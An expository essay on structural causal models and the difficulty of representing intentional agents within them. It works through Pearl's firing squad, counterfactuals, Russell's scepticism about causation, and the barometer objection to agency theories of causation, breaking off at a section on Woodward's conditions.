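# Intentional Agents in Structural Causal Models: When the Intervener Belongs to the System

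## What a structural causal model is, and why it treats the system as isolated

A structural causal model (SCM) uses equations to describe how the quantities in a system determine one another's values. It represents the quantities as variables and has one equation for each variable it explains. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use SCMs to work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system, or what would have happened if somebody had changed it. The method goes back to the 1920s, when the American biologist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of how heredity and environment affect the coats of guinea pigs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it much of its present form.

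An intentional agent observes the state of a system and acts on the system to bring about a result. Examples include a doctor who reads a chart and changes a dose, and a person who feels cold and turns on the heater. Such agents make many of the changes that people use causal models to reason about, but they are awkward to put into the models because the formalism separates a system from whatever acts on it. Someone who observes the system, wants something from it and is affected by the consequences does not fit neatly on either side.

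### The firing squad

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build a structural causal model from four ingredients. Endogenous variables are the ones whose values the model's own equations set. Exogenous variables, also called background variables, have values that the model takes as given and does not explain. Each endogenous variable has a function, its mechanism, which computes its value from other variables. Finally, a probability distribution over the background variables serves as a summary of the state of the world outside. In symbols, each endogenous variable obeys

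xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the variable's "parents", the endogenous variables that directly affect it, and uᵢ for its background term. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the graph of the model. Modellers usually require the graph to be acyclic, which means that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

Pearl's best-known illustration is a firing squad. A court may order an execution (U). The captain (C) waits for the order and signals if it comes. Two riflemen, A and B, watch the captain and shoot on the signal, and the prisoner dies (D) if either of them shoots. Every variable is true or false, and the equations are:

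- C = U
- A = C
- B = C
- D = A or B

U is the only background variable here. Nothing in the model explains why a court would order an execution.

Suppose an observer learns only that A did not shoot. Then there was no signal, so B did not shoot either, and the prisoner is alive. The observer can also infer a cause from its effect (if the prisoner is alive, the captain gave no signal) and one effect from another of the same cause (if A shot, so did B). These inferences apply ordinary logic to a system that nobody has disturbed.

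Now suppose that the captain gives no signal and A shoots anyway. Adding A = true to the four equations produces a contradiction, because A = C and C is false. Pearl resolves this by replacing the equation A = C with A = true and leaving the other three equations unchanged. Modellers call this an intervention and write it do(A = true). With C false, the remaining equations give B false and D true, so the prisoner dies although B has not fired.

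Someone who *sees* A shoot in the undisturbed system can conclude that the captain signalled and that B shot too. But if they *make* A shoot, they learn nothing about B, because A's shot no longer depends on the signal.

For this to work, the equals sign has to have a direction. The pair "A = U, C = A" has the same solutions as the pair "C = U, A = C", but the two give different results under an intervention. The first pair has the direction wrong, so making A shoot would make the captain signal. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Pearl's *Causality* (2009), treats this as the mathematical difference between structural and algebraic equations, since moving terms across the equals sign preserves the solutions but changes the meaning.

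### Common causes, common effects and new rules

The captain's signal makes A's shot and B's shot go together, although neither affects the other. A common cause of this kind is a confounder, and much of the practical use of causal models lies in telling its work apart from real influence. Bareinboim and colleagues give a small medical model in which the mistake would cost lives. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and nearly all of these patients also have high blood pressure. Doctors tend to prescribe a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not. But replace the doctors' prescribing equation with a constant, so that everybody gets the drug, and only 25% survive, whereas 40% survive if nobody gets it. On balance the drug kills. It looks good in the records because doctors mostly gave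 it to people who were likely to live anyway. (The doctors in this model, who notice a symptom and respond to it, amount to one line of algebra.)

The prisoner's death has the opposite position in its graph, as a common effect of the two shots. Modellers call a variable with arrows running into it from two others a collider. Two causes of a collider can be independent and still become informative about each other once somebody learns the collider's value. In an example from Pearl's chapter, the state of a garden sprinkler in a given season carries no information about whether it rained. Once somebody sees that the pavement is wet, it does, because if the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.

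An intervention can hold a variable at a constant, or it can replace the variable's equation with a new rule that depends on other variables. The second kind is a policy intervention, which *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) calls a mechanism change. If we tell rifleman A to shoot only when the captain does *not* signal, his equation becomes A = not C. The prisoner then dies whatever the court decides, because B shoots if the captain signals and A shoots if he doesn't. A policy can also add a new dependence. To represent a rule that turns the sprinkler off when it rains, Pearl adds an arrow from rain to sprinkler and revises the sprinkler's mechanism.

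A modeller needs more information to calculate the effect of a policy than the effect of setting a variable to a constant. In *Causal, Casual and Curious*, Pearl mentions the instruction to exercise at least 30 minutes daily. It leaves open who would do 30 minutes and who would do two hours, so nobody can calculate its effect without first specifying what people would do under it. The graph and the old data do not settle that, because it depends on how people respond to the instruction.

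### Had A held his fire

Interventions concern what happens if somebody acts, while counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case whose outcome is already at least partly known. For example, given that the prisoner is dead, would he be dead if A had not shot? Answering such a question takes three steps.

1. Abduction: use the evidence to infer the background. The prisoner is dead, so somebody shot, so the captain signalled, so the court gave the order.
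2. Action: replace A's equation with A = false.
3. Prediction: solve the altered equations with the background just inferred. The order stands, the captain signals, B shoots, and the prisoner is dead all the same.

The textbook section *Counterfactual Reasoning*, which credits the example to Pearl, points out that this is one reason for having a firing squad. Each man can tell himself that he was not responsible because the prisoner would have died without his shot, and in the model as it stands, he is right.

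Let A be nervous, though, and he has less of an excuse. Add a second background variable N, for nerves, and let A fire if he gets the signal or if his nerves make him pull the trigger, so that A = C or N. Say the court gives the order with probability 0.5 and A's nerves fail him with probability 0.2, independently of the order. There are then four possible situations:

| Order | Nerves | Probability | A fires | B fires | Prisoner | Had A held fire |
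|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 | yes | yes | dead | dead |
| yes | no | 0.4 | yes | yes | dead | dead |
| no | yes | 0.1 | yes | no | dead | alive |
| no | no | 0.4 | no | no | alive | alive |

The prisoner died, which rules out the last row and leaves a total probability of 0.6. The third row, with probability 0.1, is the only remaining row in which he would have lived if A had not fired. So the chance that A would have saved him by not firing is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

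Under a plain intervention, where somebody ties A's hands before the court has decided, the prisoner lives whenever there is no order, which has probability 0.5. The two numbers differ because the news of the death raises the probability of an order from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals by where the observations come from. With an intervention, one observes the world in which it takes place, whereas with a counterfactual, one observes a world without the intervention and asks about a world with it.

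The result depends heavily on how likely A is to fire from nerves. The university course notes *Probabilistic Counterfactuals* work through the same squad with an order probability of 0.2 and a nerves probability of 0.4, starting from the fact that A shot. (In this model, that is equivalent to knowing that the prisoner is dead, because B never fires unless A does.) The probability that there had been an order is then 0.20/0.52, or about 0.38. This is also the probability that the prisoner would have died anyway, so with these values the excuse is more likely to fail than to hold.

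A twin model, also called a twin network, combines all three steps in a single diagram containing two copies of the model. One copy has the variables C, A, B and D and represents what happened. The other has C\*, A\*, B\* and D\* and represents what would have happened, with A\* fixed at false and no arrows running into it. The two copies share the background variables U and N. Evidence enters at D in the first copy, changes the probabilities of U and N, and passes from U through C\* and B\* to D\*. N has no arrow into the second copy because A\* no longer depends on nervousness. Sharing the background variables ensures that both copies describe the same execution, with the same court and soldier on the same day. With separate background variables, the second copy would describe some other execution, and the death in the first would have no bearing on it.

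Counterfactuals are also the reason for writing equations with background terms instead of probabilities. Pearl's chapter describes a trial in which half the treated patients die, and so do half the untreated patients. One patient, Joe, took the treatment and died. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, in which case Joe would have died anyway. Or it may kill everyone who would otherwise have lived and save everyone who would otherwise have died, in which case it killed Joe. No amount of data from such a trial can distinguish these possibilities, because no patient is observed both with and without the treatment. We can tell whether the treatment killed Joe only from the mechanism for each individual, including that individual's background term.

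### Three meanings of "isolated"

Compagno and Zennaro write that a structural causal model (SCM) represents a system in isolation. The endogenous variables behave as a closed mechanism, and whatever the background variables represent goes on independently of the system. This description, with the usual interpretation of the do-operator, combines three separate assumptions, and a model can satisfy some of them without satisfying all three.

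One assumption is that the background terms are independent of each other. An acyclic model with this property is called Markovian. In data from such a model, each variable should be independent of all its non-descendants once the values of its parents are known. In Pearl's chapter, the independence of the background terms follows from two commitments by the modeller: to include every variable that causes two or more others, and to accept the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that two things correlate only if one causes the other or something else causes both. Nothing outside the model could then make two background terms correlate.

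The firing squad calculation used this assumption when it multiplied 0.5 by 0.2. If A's nerves still fail one day in five, but only on days when no order comes, the prisoner dies with probability 0.7. The probability that he dies and would have lived had A held fire is 0.2, so the chance that holding fire would have saved him, given that he died, is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If A panics only when there *is* an order, that chance is zero. All three cases have the same equations and the same separate probabilities of an order and of A's nerves failing.

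Modellers can drop the assumption that background terms are independent without much difficulty. Bareinboim and colleagues work with the wider class of semi-Markovian models, which allow dependent background terms. Modellers usually mark such a dependence with a double-headed arrow. Some questions can then no longer be answered from the available data, but the notion of an intervention does not change.

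It would not survive the loss of autonomy, the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay as they are. Without it, do(A = true) would be useless as a tool, since striking out A's equation might alter B's, and no one could say how. Pearl's chapter illustrates autonomy with a market, in which q is the quantity that households buy, p the price, i household income and w the wage rate:

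- q = b₁p + d₁i + u₁
- p = b₂q + d₂w + u₂

Buyers follow the upper equation and manufacturers the lower one. This model has a cycle, which Pearl interprets as a long-run balance between the two. If a government fixes the price at p₀, we replace the manufacturers' equation with p = p₀ and calculate the new demand from the unchanged buyers' equation.

Pearl himself notes, citing the economist Robert Lucas, that consumers normally respond to price controls by hoarding, because they expect shortages. The policy therefore changes their behaviour beyond the effect of the new price. Pearl answers that such cases "simply call for more elaborate equations to capture consumers' expectations", for instance by letting b₁ and d₁ depend on the price. The formalism does allow a richer model, and a good one would include the hoarding, but the modeller needs to know beforehand how people will react to a policy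 they have not yet faced. Pipes and circuits do not raise this problem, because their response to an intervention does not depend on why someone made it.

The same problem can arise in the firing squad example, where B's equation is B = C. If A fires without a signal and B also fires, because he is startled or assumes he missed a signal, then the model's prediction for B under do(A = true) is wrong. Adding an arrow from A to B can repair the model, but this amounts to a discovery about what B pays attention to.

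The remaining assumption is that interventions come from outside the system. Pearl's advice is to "view actions as external entities, originating from outside our theory", and to distinguish them from behaviour within it. He recognises that the same act can be described in both ways. An observer can treat a tax rate as a variable that responds to economic conditions, while the minister about to set it regards it as still open. Pearl models the minister's deliberation by cutting the arrows into the tax rate, exactly as he cuts the arrow into A.

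Bareinboim and colleagues likewise speak of changes that arise "from outside the modeled system", and add in a note that in many settings this means that an agent outside the system acts deliberately. Cutting the arrows is supposed to ensure that, if Y changes after someone sets X, the change came about through X. A randomised trial does this physically by letting something like a coin flip, which has no connection with the patients' health, decide who gets the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions two more general philosophical accounts of what counts as outside. On James Woodward's account, an intervention is a causal process that operates independently of the other variables in the model, while David Lewis's allows one to imagine a minor miracle.

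A coin and a miracle have something in common that a minister lacks. Neither looks at the system first.

### Where the rifleman is

The example represents Rifleman A in three ways. When he does his duty, he is an equation, A = C. When nervousness overcomes him, he is a random disturbance, N. When he "decides to shoot" without a signal, he is the unseen source of a surgery on his own equation. Because the prose around the model describes him as a man throughout, readers can easily miss these changes in how he is represented mathematically.

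None of the three represents his point of view, including what he wants. Only the equation includes something he responds to, the signal, but it would be the same if he were a bulb controlled by a switch. The nerves are by definition unrelated to anything he sees. The surgery comes closest to an action in the ordinary sense but contains the least information, because do(A = true) records only that A fires. It leaves out what he saw, what he wanted, and whether he would have fired if things had looked different.

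The same omission occurs in a milder example, the gas grill that the Stanford Encyclopedia uses to introduce structural equations. Its exogenous variables are whether the gas is connected, where the knob is set, whether the igniter has been pressed and whether there is meat on the grill. A cook controls all four, and presumably checks the meat and adjusts the knob from time to time, but the model does not include the cook.

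Writing the missing part into the model can leave the equations with no solution. Suppose that A wants the prisoner dead, whatever the court decides, but would rather not fire himself. He will shoot if and only if the prisoner is not going to die, so the obvious equation is A = not D. If the captain gives no signal, B does not fire, so D = A. Together with A = not D, this implies that the prisoner is dead if and only if he is alive, which is a contradiction.

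One can avoid this by writing A = not B, since B's shot is the only other thing that could kill the prisoner. This equation is a valid policy intervention, creates no cycle, and predicts what A does in every situation the model covers. But it leaves out the prisoner's death, which is the whole point of A's behaviour. A man who did not care about the prisoner, and merely disliked firing at the same moment as B, would have the same equation. The two men would behave differently if something changed, for example if they both learned that B's rifle held blanks. The man who wants the prisoner dead would then fire whether or not B did, while the other would go on as before. So a rule that fits an agent's behaviour may still fail to be autonomous, in the sense that it can change when another mechanism in the system changes, because the agent knows about that mechanism and cares about its outcome.

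There are two natural ways to describe such a man. In the first, he stands outside the modelled system and intervenes on it, a view Compagno and Zennaro take from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In the second, he is part of the system, with a variable and an equation of his own, like the doctors who prescribed the drug.

Placing the intervener outside the model is not enough if his actions depend on what happens inside it. Suppose an onlooker takes over A's rifle at every execution and fires it only when B does not fire. Each act is a textbook intervention, do(A = true) on some days and do(A = false) on others, and neither expression mentions B. Yet across the executions, the two rifles never fire together. The graph with A's incoming arrow cut gives no reason to expect this pattern.

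If the modeller puts him inside the system, an arrow from B to A explains the pattern. But his firing is then part of how the system runs, and an intervention would be something that a further person does to him. Compagno and Zennaro object that this erases the difference between what the system does when left alone and what it does when an agent acts on it. Losing that distinction may not matter to a modeller who only wants to forecast the next execution, but it matters to one who wants to know what the agent contributed.

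Both descriptions run into a problem at the boundary between what the equations explain and what comes from outside them. That boundary is meant for influences that cross it only once, from outside to inside. An agent's influence starts in the system, passes through what he sees and wants, and returns as an act. Wherever the modeller draws the boundary, it either cuts through this loop or encloses it, in which case the act is no longer an intervention. Including more of the agent in the model moves the boundary outward, but *do* then has its usual meaning only if someone else is outside the model. As Pearl has acknowledged, a model of the entire universe would leave no one outside to intervene.

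## The hand and the eye: drawing the boundary through an agent

Pearl's remark about the entire universe is part of a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that an advanced science has no use for causes. *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a 1996 public lecture that closes the book *Causality* (Pearl, 2009), illustrates the reply with a drawing by René Descartes in which light reaches a person's eye and the person's hand moves. Pearl cuts the picture in two ways, one in which the hand acts on the light and one in which the light acts on the hand.

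### Russell's argument and Pearl's answer

Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, wrote that physics had stopped looking for causes because there are none. He compared the law of causality to the monarchy, a relic that survives "only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm". He gave the example of bodies that attract one another by gravity. From their positions and velocities at one instant, an astronomer can calculate their positions at any other instant, earlier or later. The calculation does not identify one arrangement as a cause and another as its effect.

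Russell also argued that nothing smaller than the whole state of a system can guarantee what happens next. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, explains this with 26 billiard balls. Ball A hits ball B, which is at rest, and B rolls away. Nobody can derive B's motion from the positions and velocities of A and B alone, even though it seems obvious that A made B move. The derivation needs all 26 balls, because it also matters that the others, such as ball D, did not get in the way. If a cause has to guarantee its effect, then only the state of the whole table qualifies as a cause, and a state described in that much detail will almost certainly never occur again. Russell concluded that no science could be about such causes.

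His premises may support less than he wanted. Jovanović and Lazarević (2025) point out that even if fundamental physics contains no causation, it is unclear why that would make the notion of a cause senseless or impossible to define.

Pearl accepts that the equations of physics are symmetric. In his view, somebody who asks whether A causes B or B causes A is comparing two models, one without the equation for A and the other without the equation for B. He imagines Russell objecting that there is only one model of the world, all the equations of physics put together. Pearl agrees that if the model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing then separates the manipulator from the manipulated. But scientists hardly ever study the entire universe. They cut out a piece and treat the rest as background. For Pearl, the choice of what to include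 and what to leave out creates the asymmetry between cause and effect.

Taken as a whole, the drawing depicts a mass of particles and photons that obey Schrödinger's equation, which is symmetric and so has no causal direction. If we isolate the part with the object, the motion of the hand changes the angle of a light ray. If we isolate the brain instead, the light ray makes the hand move. Pearl concludes that how we carve up the universe determines the direction we associate with cause and effect.

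### A loop of two equations

A small invented model makes it possible to check this claim. Suppose a man holds a candle in front of a ruler. H is the position of his hand on the ruler, and L is the position from which the light seems to him to come. He moves his hand according to what he sees:

- L = H
- H = 0.5L + 1

The upper equation describes the optics and the lower one describes the man's nervous system. The model has a cycle, like Pearl's market, and its solution again represents the state in which things settle. Cyclic models can have several solutions or none, but this one has exactly one, H = L = 2.

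To isolate the object, we keep L = H and let something outside set the hand's position. If the hand is at 4, the light comes from 4. To isolate the brain, we keep H = 0.5L + 1 and let something outside set where the light seems to come from. If a prism in front of the man's eye makes the light appear to come from 4, his hand goes to 3.

We get the same results if we intervene on the whole loop, without first cutting anything out. Under do(H = 4), we remove the nervous system's equation and keep L = H, so L is 4. Under do(L = 4), we remove the optical equation, and H is 3. In his lecture, Pearl defines Y as a cause of Z if, once we remove the equation for Y, the solution for Z depends on the value we give Y. By that definition, the hand and the light are causes of each other. The closed loop therefore has two causal directions, whereas Pearl's description of the drawing would lead one to expect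 none.

Nothing in the loop could carry out the intervention. Left alone, the loop stays at 2. A companion could grip the man's hand and move it to 4, but a modeller who adds the companion, with G for the position of the grip, gets G = 4, H = G and L = H. This model settles at 4 without any surgery, and intervening on it would require yet another person, as with the onlooker who took over A's rifle. A model of the universe already includes everyone, so Pearl is right that nobody would be left to intervene, but one can still write the intervention down and calculate its consequences.

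Pearl lists three things that a causal model has and a set of symmetric equations lacks: a distinction between inside and outside, a separate equation for each independent mechanism, and surgery on those mechanisms. The candle model has separate mechanisms and allows surgery even when it has no outside. Descartes' drawing, described as particles and photons, has neither an outside nor separate mechanisms. Even someone outside the system would find no equation for the hand to delete. The drawing therefore loses its causal direction at least partly because Pearl describes it in terms of particles and photons, and a smaller system described that way would lose it too.

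The two cuts also may not reverse anything. If they gave opposite readings of a single relation, light from 4 would go with a hand at 4 in both cases. But the prism sends the hand to 3, because that result comes from the man's nervous system, not from optics. The hand affects the light by one mechanism and the light affects the hand by another, and in each case the cause comes first. Moving the boundary changes which half of the loop we are looking at without reversing cause and effect in either half.

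In a real reversal, we would take the light as given and say that it determined where the hand had been a moment *earlier*. Algebra allows this, since L = H can be solved for H, but hardly anyone would say that the light had put the hand there. Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us*, nevertheless reads Pearl as leaving room for such a reversal. On her reading, the choice of exogenous and endogenous variables works like a frame of reference in physics, where two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Formally, a modeller can choose exogenous variables that come later than the endogenous ones. People seldom do this because the answers would not help them decide what to do, which is a fact about people that Descartes' drawing does not explain.

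### The standpoint of someone deciding

Pearl's lecture begins in the ancient world, where, he says, the only causes were agents, meaning gods, people and animals. Objects became causes too when engineers built machines with many ropes and pulleys. When such a machine broke down, a broken rope was a more useful explanation than the operator, because somebody could replace the rope.

In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), the philosopher Huw Price argues that causal concepts still depend on the viewpoint of an agent who is deliberating. A person deciding what to do treats the past as fixed and the future as open. Price asks us to imagine creatures in a region of the universe where entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, decreases in the direction we call the future, instead of increasing as it does here. They would remember what we call the future and make plans about what we call the past. They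 would therefore regard our effects as causes, and Price holds that their perspective would be as valid as ours. He compares the difference between cause and effect to the difference between "us" and "them", which depends on who is speaking.

On this view, the man with the candle can be a cause while remaining part of the loop. While he decides where to put his hand, its position is open to him, and what he will see next depends on it. A scientist deciding where to put the prism can treat the same hand movement as an effect of the light. These accounts are compatible because the man and the scientist are deciding about different things.

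Fernandes develops an account along these lines. Suppose Tamsin takes an umbrella to stay dry. For Fernandes, the umbrella counts as a cause of her staying dry exactly when a decision to take it for that purpose would give good grounds for believing that she will stay dry. Fernandes also requires that Tamsin's beliefs not already settle what she will decide, and that her decision settle what she will do. If Tamsin had a complete model of herself, including an equation for her own decision, she would have to set that equation aside while deciding, much as Pearl's minister does with the equation for the tax rate.

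James Woodward, whose account of interventions the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, objects to giving human beings such a privileged position. A coin flip can take the place of a human action, because only a manipulation's causes and effects matter, not whether a human being carried it out. If causal claims were partly about human beings, a biologist's causal claims about a cell would be too.

Ismael sides with Woodward about what causal claims mean. She uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about another world, where a different chemical looks and tastes like water and plays the same role in people's lives. Most philosophers respond that this substance is not water, whatever the inhabitants call it. Price's creatures may likewise be using the word "cause" for something else. When Ismael tried the example on her classes and on friends who are not philosophers, most had no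 strong intuition and the rest disagreed. She takes this as a sign that "cause" does not work like "near", because everyone who can use "near" knows that it depends on where the speaker is. An informal poll is weak evidence, but it counts at least as much against the view that the ordinary word obviously has a fixed direction.

She also agrees with Price that our causal concepts get their direction from the situation of the creatures who use them. In her view, that situation explains why the concepts are useful to us, but it isn't part of what we assert when we say that the hand moved the light.

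Price and Peter Menzies proposed a theory that ties cause and effect to our ability to intervene as agents. Replying to Woodward, Price says that this theory is closer to Woodward's than Woodward believes, and that its subjectivity "survives unscathed". Part of Price's argument still holds when a coin flip replaces the experimenter's hand. The coin takes the human being out of the intervention, but the experimenter still tosses it first and looks for the results afterwards. Woodward's definition assumes this order, which Price was trying to explain.

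In *The Practical Arrow*, a commentary on Ismael, Price also doubts that being part of the system is enough to make someone an agent, and asks whether an observer who can refer to itself must be one. Suppose the man with the candle has a paralysed arm, and his companion moves it for him. He sees the light, knows that the hand in front of him is his own, and can predict the light from the hand's position. He is still inside the boundary, but he has nothing to decide.

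### What a description of the whole leaves out

A second man stands beside the first. He also holds a candle, but he keeps his eyes shut and his hand at 2, so his equations are H = 2 and L = H. If nothing disturbs them, both men's hands stay at 2. If a prism shifts the light to 4, the first man's hand moves to 3 and the second man's hand stays at 2. Somebody who knew only how the two systems behave when undisturbed could not tell which man was looking.

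*Causal Content and Global Laws* (Ismael, 2018) makes this point in general form against Russell. Suppose the laws guarantee that A is always k times B, and a later variable C can be calculated from A and B. A may cause C, or B may cause C and A may have nothing to do with it, or neither may cause C and all three may be effects of some earlier variable D. To find out, we would have to know what would happen to C if A changed while B stayed the same, but the laws rule out such a change.

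Ismael's everyday example is a washing machine. A single function from its initial state to its final state would be enough to predict what it does. But someone who wants to repair it needs to know how the drum would respond to inputs it never gets from the rest of the machine. This information is in the rules for the separate parts. It is lost when we connect the parts and keep only the rule for the whole, because each part then moves within a narrower range. Ismael concludes that models of open subsystems, the kind scientists isolate in a laboratory, can contain causal information that the laws for the whole do not.

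Ismael considers the objection that a law for the whole might apply to every possible starting arrangement, including ones that never occur. If the first man's hand starts at 4, it moves to 3, then to 2.5, then to 2.25, and so on towards 2, while the second man's hand goes straight to 2. A law that covers all starting positions would therefore distinguish the two men without help from outside. Ismael accepts that such a theory would recover the missing information, but she replies that physicists know which starting arrangements are possible only because they know what the parts are and how they can fit together.

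That seems right as an account of how we come to know such a law, but it doesn't show that the law, once we have it, is missing anything. Russell's own example is awkward for Ismael because Newton's equations apply to any number of bodies in any arrangement. She answers that Russell mistakenly treated the law of our particular universe, with its actual contents already filled in, as basic. In her view, the basic laws are those that govern the components.

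Ismael says explicitly that agents can be parts of the machinery they use. The man who can see is part of the loop, but if he knows that L = H, he knows that he can make the light come from 4 by putting his hand there. He needs to know only this half of the loop, which is the half he does not supply himself.

### Can interventionists accept Russell's premises?

Interventionists such as Woodward hold that X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Several of them would like to agree with Russell about fundamental physics and still keep causes in biology, medicine and economics. *Causation, Physics and the Constitution of Reality* (2007) collects several attempts to do this. According to one review, all its contributors, unlike Russell, stress the value of causal judgments for deciding what to do.

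The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in *What Russell got right* (2007), starts from Pearl's passage about the entire universe, as do Woodward and Antony Eagle. Reutlinger, in *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians*, reconstructs their shared argument, which is that causal claims are true or false only of open systems, meaning systems with surroundings from which an intervention could come. Biologists and economists study open systems, but fundamental physics describes the universe, which has no surroundings. So biology can contain causes and fundamental physics cannot, just as Russell said. On this argument, the hand of the man with the candle can be a cause as long as there is a room around him.

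Hitchcock's position allows physicists to keep talking about causes. Mathias Frisch's *Causal Reasoning in Physics* (2014) shows that they use causal principles to choose between solutions of the equations of electromagnetism. According to a review of the book, Hitchcock and Woodward can accept this, since they seem to deny only that causal relations are part of the fundamental structure of the world.

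Reutlinger thinks the argument from open systems still fails, because Woodward requires only that an intervention be *logically* possible. We can imagine adding a particle to a closed universe that obeys Newton's laws, where it changes the velocity of another particle. The laws determine what would happen next. This intervention is coherent even though the system has no surroundings, and so is do(H = 4) in the closed candle model. A defender might answer that a universe with an additional particle would be a different universe, so nobody has intervened on the original. Reutlinger replies that it would still be similar enough for us to work out what would have happened, and he doubts that interventionists want to rely on claims about the essence of the universe.

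Reutlinger doesn't think this shows that closed universes contain causes or that Russell was wrong, because causes come before their effects and the mere possibility of intervening does not produce this order. If interventions can only affect what comes later, the argument assumes the asymmetry it was supposed to explain. If they can also act backwards or instantaneously, the symmetric laws let us calculate a different past from an altered present as easily as a different future. There would be truths about what would be different if something changed, but no distinction between causes and effects.

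Reutlinger finds a similar circularity in the word "open", since a system is open if causal influences from outside can reach it. Woodward admits that he defines interventions in causal terms, but argues that this is harmless in an account of what causal claims mean. Reutlinger does not dispute that defence. But an explanation of how causes arise in a world that has none at the fundamental level cannot presuppose them.

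As an alternative, Reutlinger considers an explanation from statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of large objects from that of their particles. The explanation adds two assumptions to the symmetric laws: that the universe began in a state of low entropy, and that all the microscopic arrangements compatible with this beginning were equally probable. Together they imply that entropy will very probably increase, so that ice melts in warm water and does not form there by itself. Supporters argue that the same assumptions give causes their direction. Reutlinger finds this attractive but says interventionists cannot simply adopt it, because it is unclear how the physical facts that make causal claims true relate to what the claims mean.

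Ismael, in *Causation in a Physical World*, accepts most of the physical explanation and adds the agent to it. Given the present state of the world as far as anyone could observe or record it, a small local change affects the future but leaves the observable past as it was. Creatures can therefore evolve that store information about the past and use it to influence the future, and some eventually think in terms of causes. Ismael says causes are "partly inside, partly outside" the head. She therefore concedes to Price that agents are part of the explanation, and to Woodward that the routes by which agents bring things about are real.

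### Finding out from the inside

According to Reutlinger, Pearl's remark also sounds plausible because Pearl is interested in how investigators discover causes. Somebody who learns about a system by intervening on it has to be outside it in some sense, so a system with no outside couldn't be investigated this way. Causal claims about it could still be true or false. In the candle example, the man's hand moves the light whether or not anyone is outside the loop, but as long as he lets the light guide his hand, he may have trouble finding out how much of what he sees is his own doing.

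By Ismael's practical test, experimenters can treat a variable as "outside" a system if they can manipulate it and its causes are uncorrelated with the variables they are studying. The man's hand fails this test in a study of the light, because the light helps determine the hand's position. It passes if his companion tosses a coin and puts the hand at 1 for heads and 4 for tails, even though the companion is in the same room and is made of the same sort of particles. Ismael's own examples of outside sources are a coin flip, a random number generator and a laboratory assistant who chooses values at will. The assistant is a doubtful example, because an assistant who glances at the light before choosing fails the test for the same reason as the man with the candle.

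## The experimenter and the barometer: when a person's act counts as an intervention

Low atmospheric pressure makes a barometer's needle drop, and it often brings a storm. The needle has no effect on the weather, so nobody can start a storm by moving it. Philosophers use this case to test accounts of causation. James Woodward pointed out that the needle's lack of effect is harder to establish than it looks if the person moving it checks the pressure first, like the laboratory assistant who glances at the light before choosing.

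Suppose the pressure is low on half of all days, and storms follow low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.1. The overall probability of a storm is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the barometer works perfectly, the probability of a storm is 0.8 given a low reading and 0.1 given a high one, but only because the pressure, a confounder, affects both the reading and the chance of a storm.

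### Causes as means

*Causation as a Secondary Quality* (Menzies and Price, 1993) proposes that an event A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. It defines effective means using "agent probabilities". The agent probability of B given A is the probability that B would happen if one chose to bring about A as a free act. A is a means to B if that probability is higher than it would be if one chose to prevent A. *Taking Control* (Strandin, 2020) explains that the account uses probabilities because they allow for causes that make their effects more likely without guaranteeing them.

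When someone sets the barometer's reading, the reading depends on that person's decision instead of on the weather, so it is no longer evidence about the pressure. The probability of a storm is 0.45 whichever reading the person chooses, which means the needle does not cause the storm.

"Bringing about" sounds like another name for causing, which would make the definition circular. Menzies and Price answered by comparing the case to colour. One can explain "red" as "looks red to normal observers in normal conditions" without circularity, because a child can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without a definition. Likewise, everybody has experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Menzies and Price thought people could learn what "bringing about" means from that experience before they had any concept of a cause.

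Menzies and Price also had to account for causes that nobody can manipulate. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but no one can move the plates. They said that the earthquake resembles situations people can control, such as seismologists' artificial simulations of moving plates, in features that are not themselves causal. Woodward disputes this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Small models often go wrong when scaled up, because processes they leave out become important at full size. To know that a simulation resembles the earth in the right way, we have to know that the same causes are at work in both.

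### An experimenter who looks first

Woodward's counterexample changes the barometer story slightly. The experimenter finds out the pressure and then freely chooses to set the dial to match it. Storms come with probability 0.8 when he sets it low and 0.1 when he sets it high. The dial and storms are still correlated even though he sets the dial freely, so by Menzies and Price's test the dial causes storms. An experimenter who did the opposite, setting the dial high whenever the pressure was low, would find that storms come with probability 0.8 when the dial is high, and might conclude that turning it down prevents them.

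If a coin flip sets the dial, the pressure is low on half of the low-dial days and half of the high-dial days. The probability of a storm is then 0.45 in both cases, the same as under do(dial = low).

The experimenter's act is free whether "free" means that nobody forced it or that earlier events did not determine it, since the experimenter could have set the dial differently. A defender of Menzies and Price might reply that they meant an idealised act with no causes outside the agent, and some of their wording supports this. But on that reading, a person who acts on what he sees is not acting freely, which excludes most of what people do on purpose.

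Price had suggested in 1991 that the act needs an independent causal history. That deals with the experimenter who looks, though Woodward remarks that it has little to do with the ordinary meaning of freedom. An independent history is also not enough to make an act an intervention. In a drug trial, a coin that has no connection with anybody's health might decide who gets a pill. The drug does nothing, but patients who know that somebody is treating them recover with probability 0.5, and the others with probability 0.3. Getting the pill is then correlated with recovery, because handing it over affects the outcome by a second route, through what the patients believe. In Strandin's version the second route could be the glass of water that comes with the pill. Giving the other group a dummy pill and a glass of water would bring both groups to 0.5 and show that the drug does nothing.

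### Woodward's conditions

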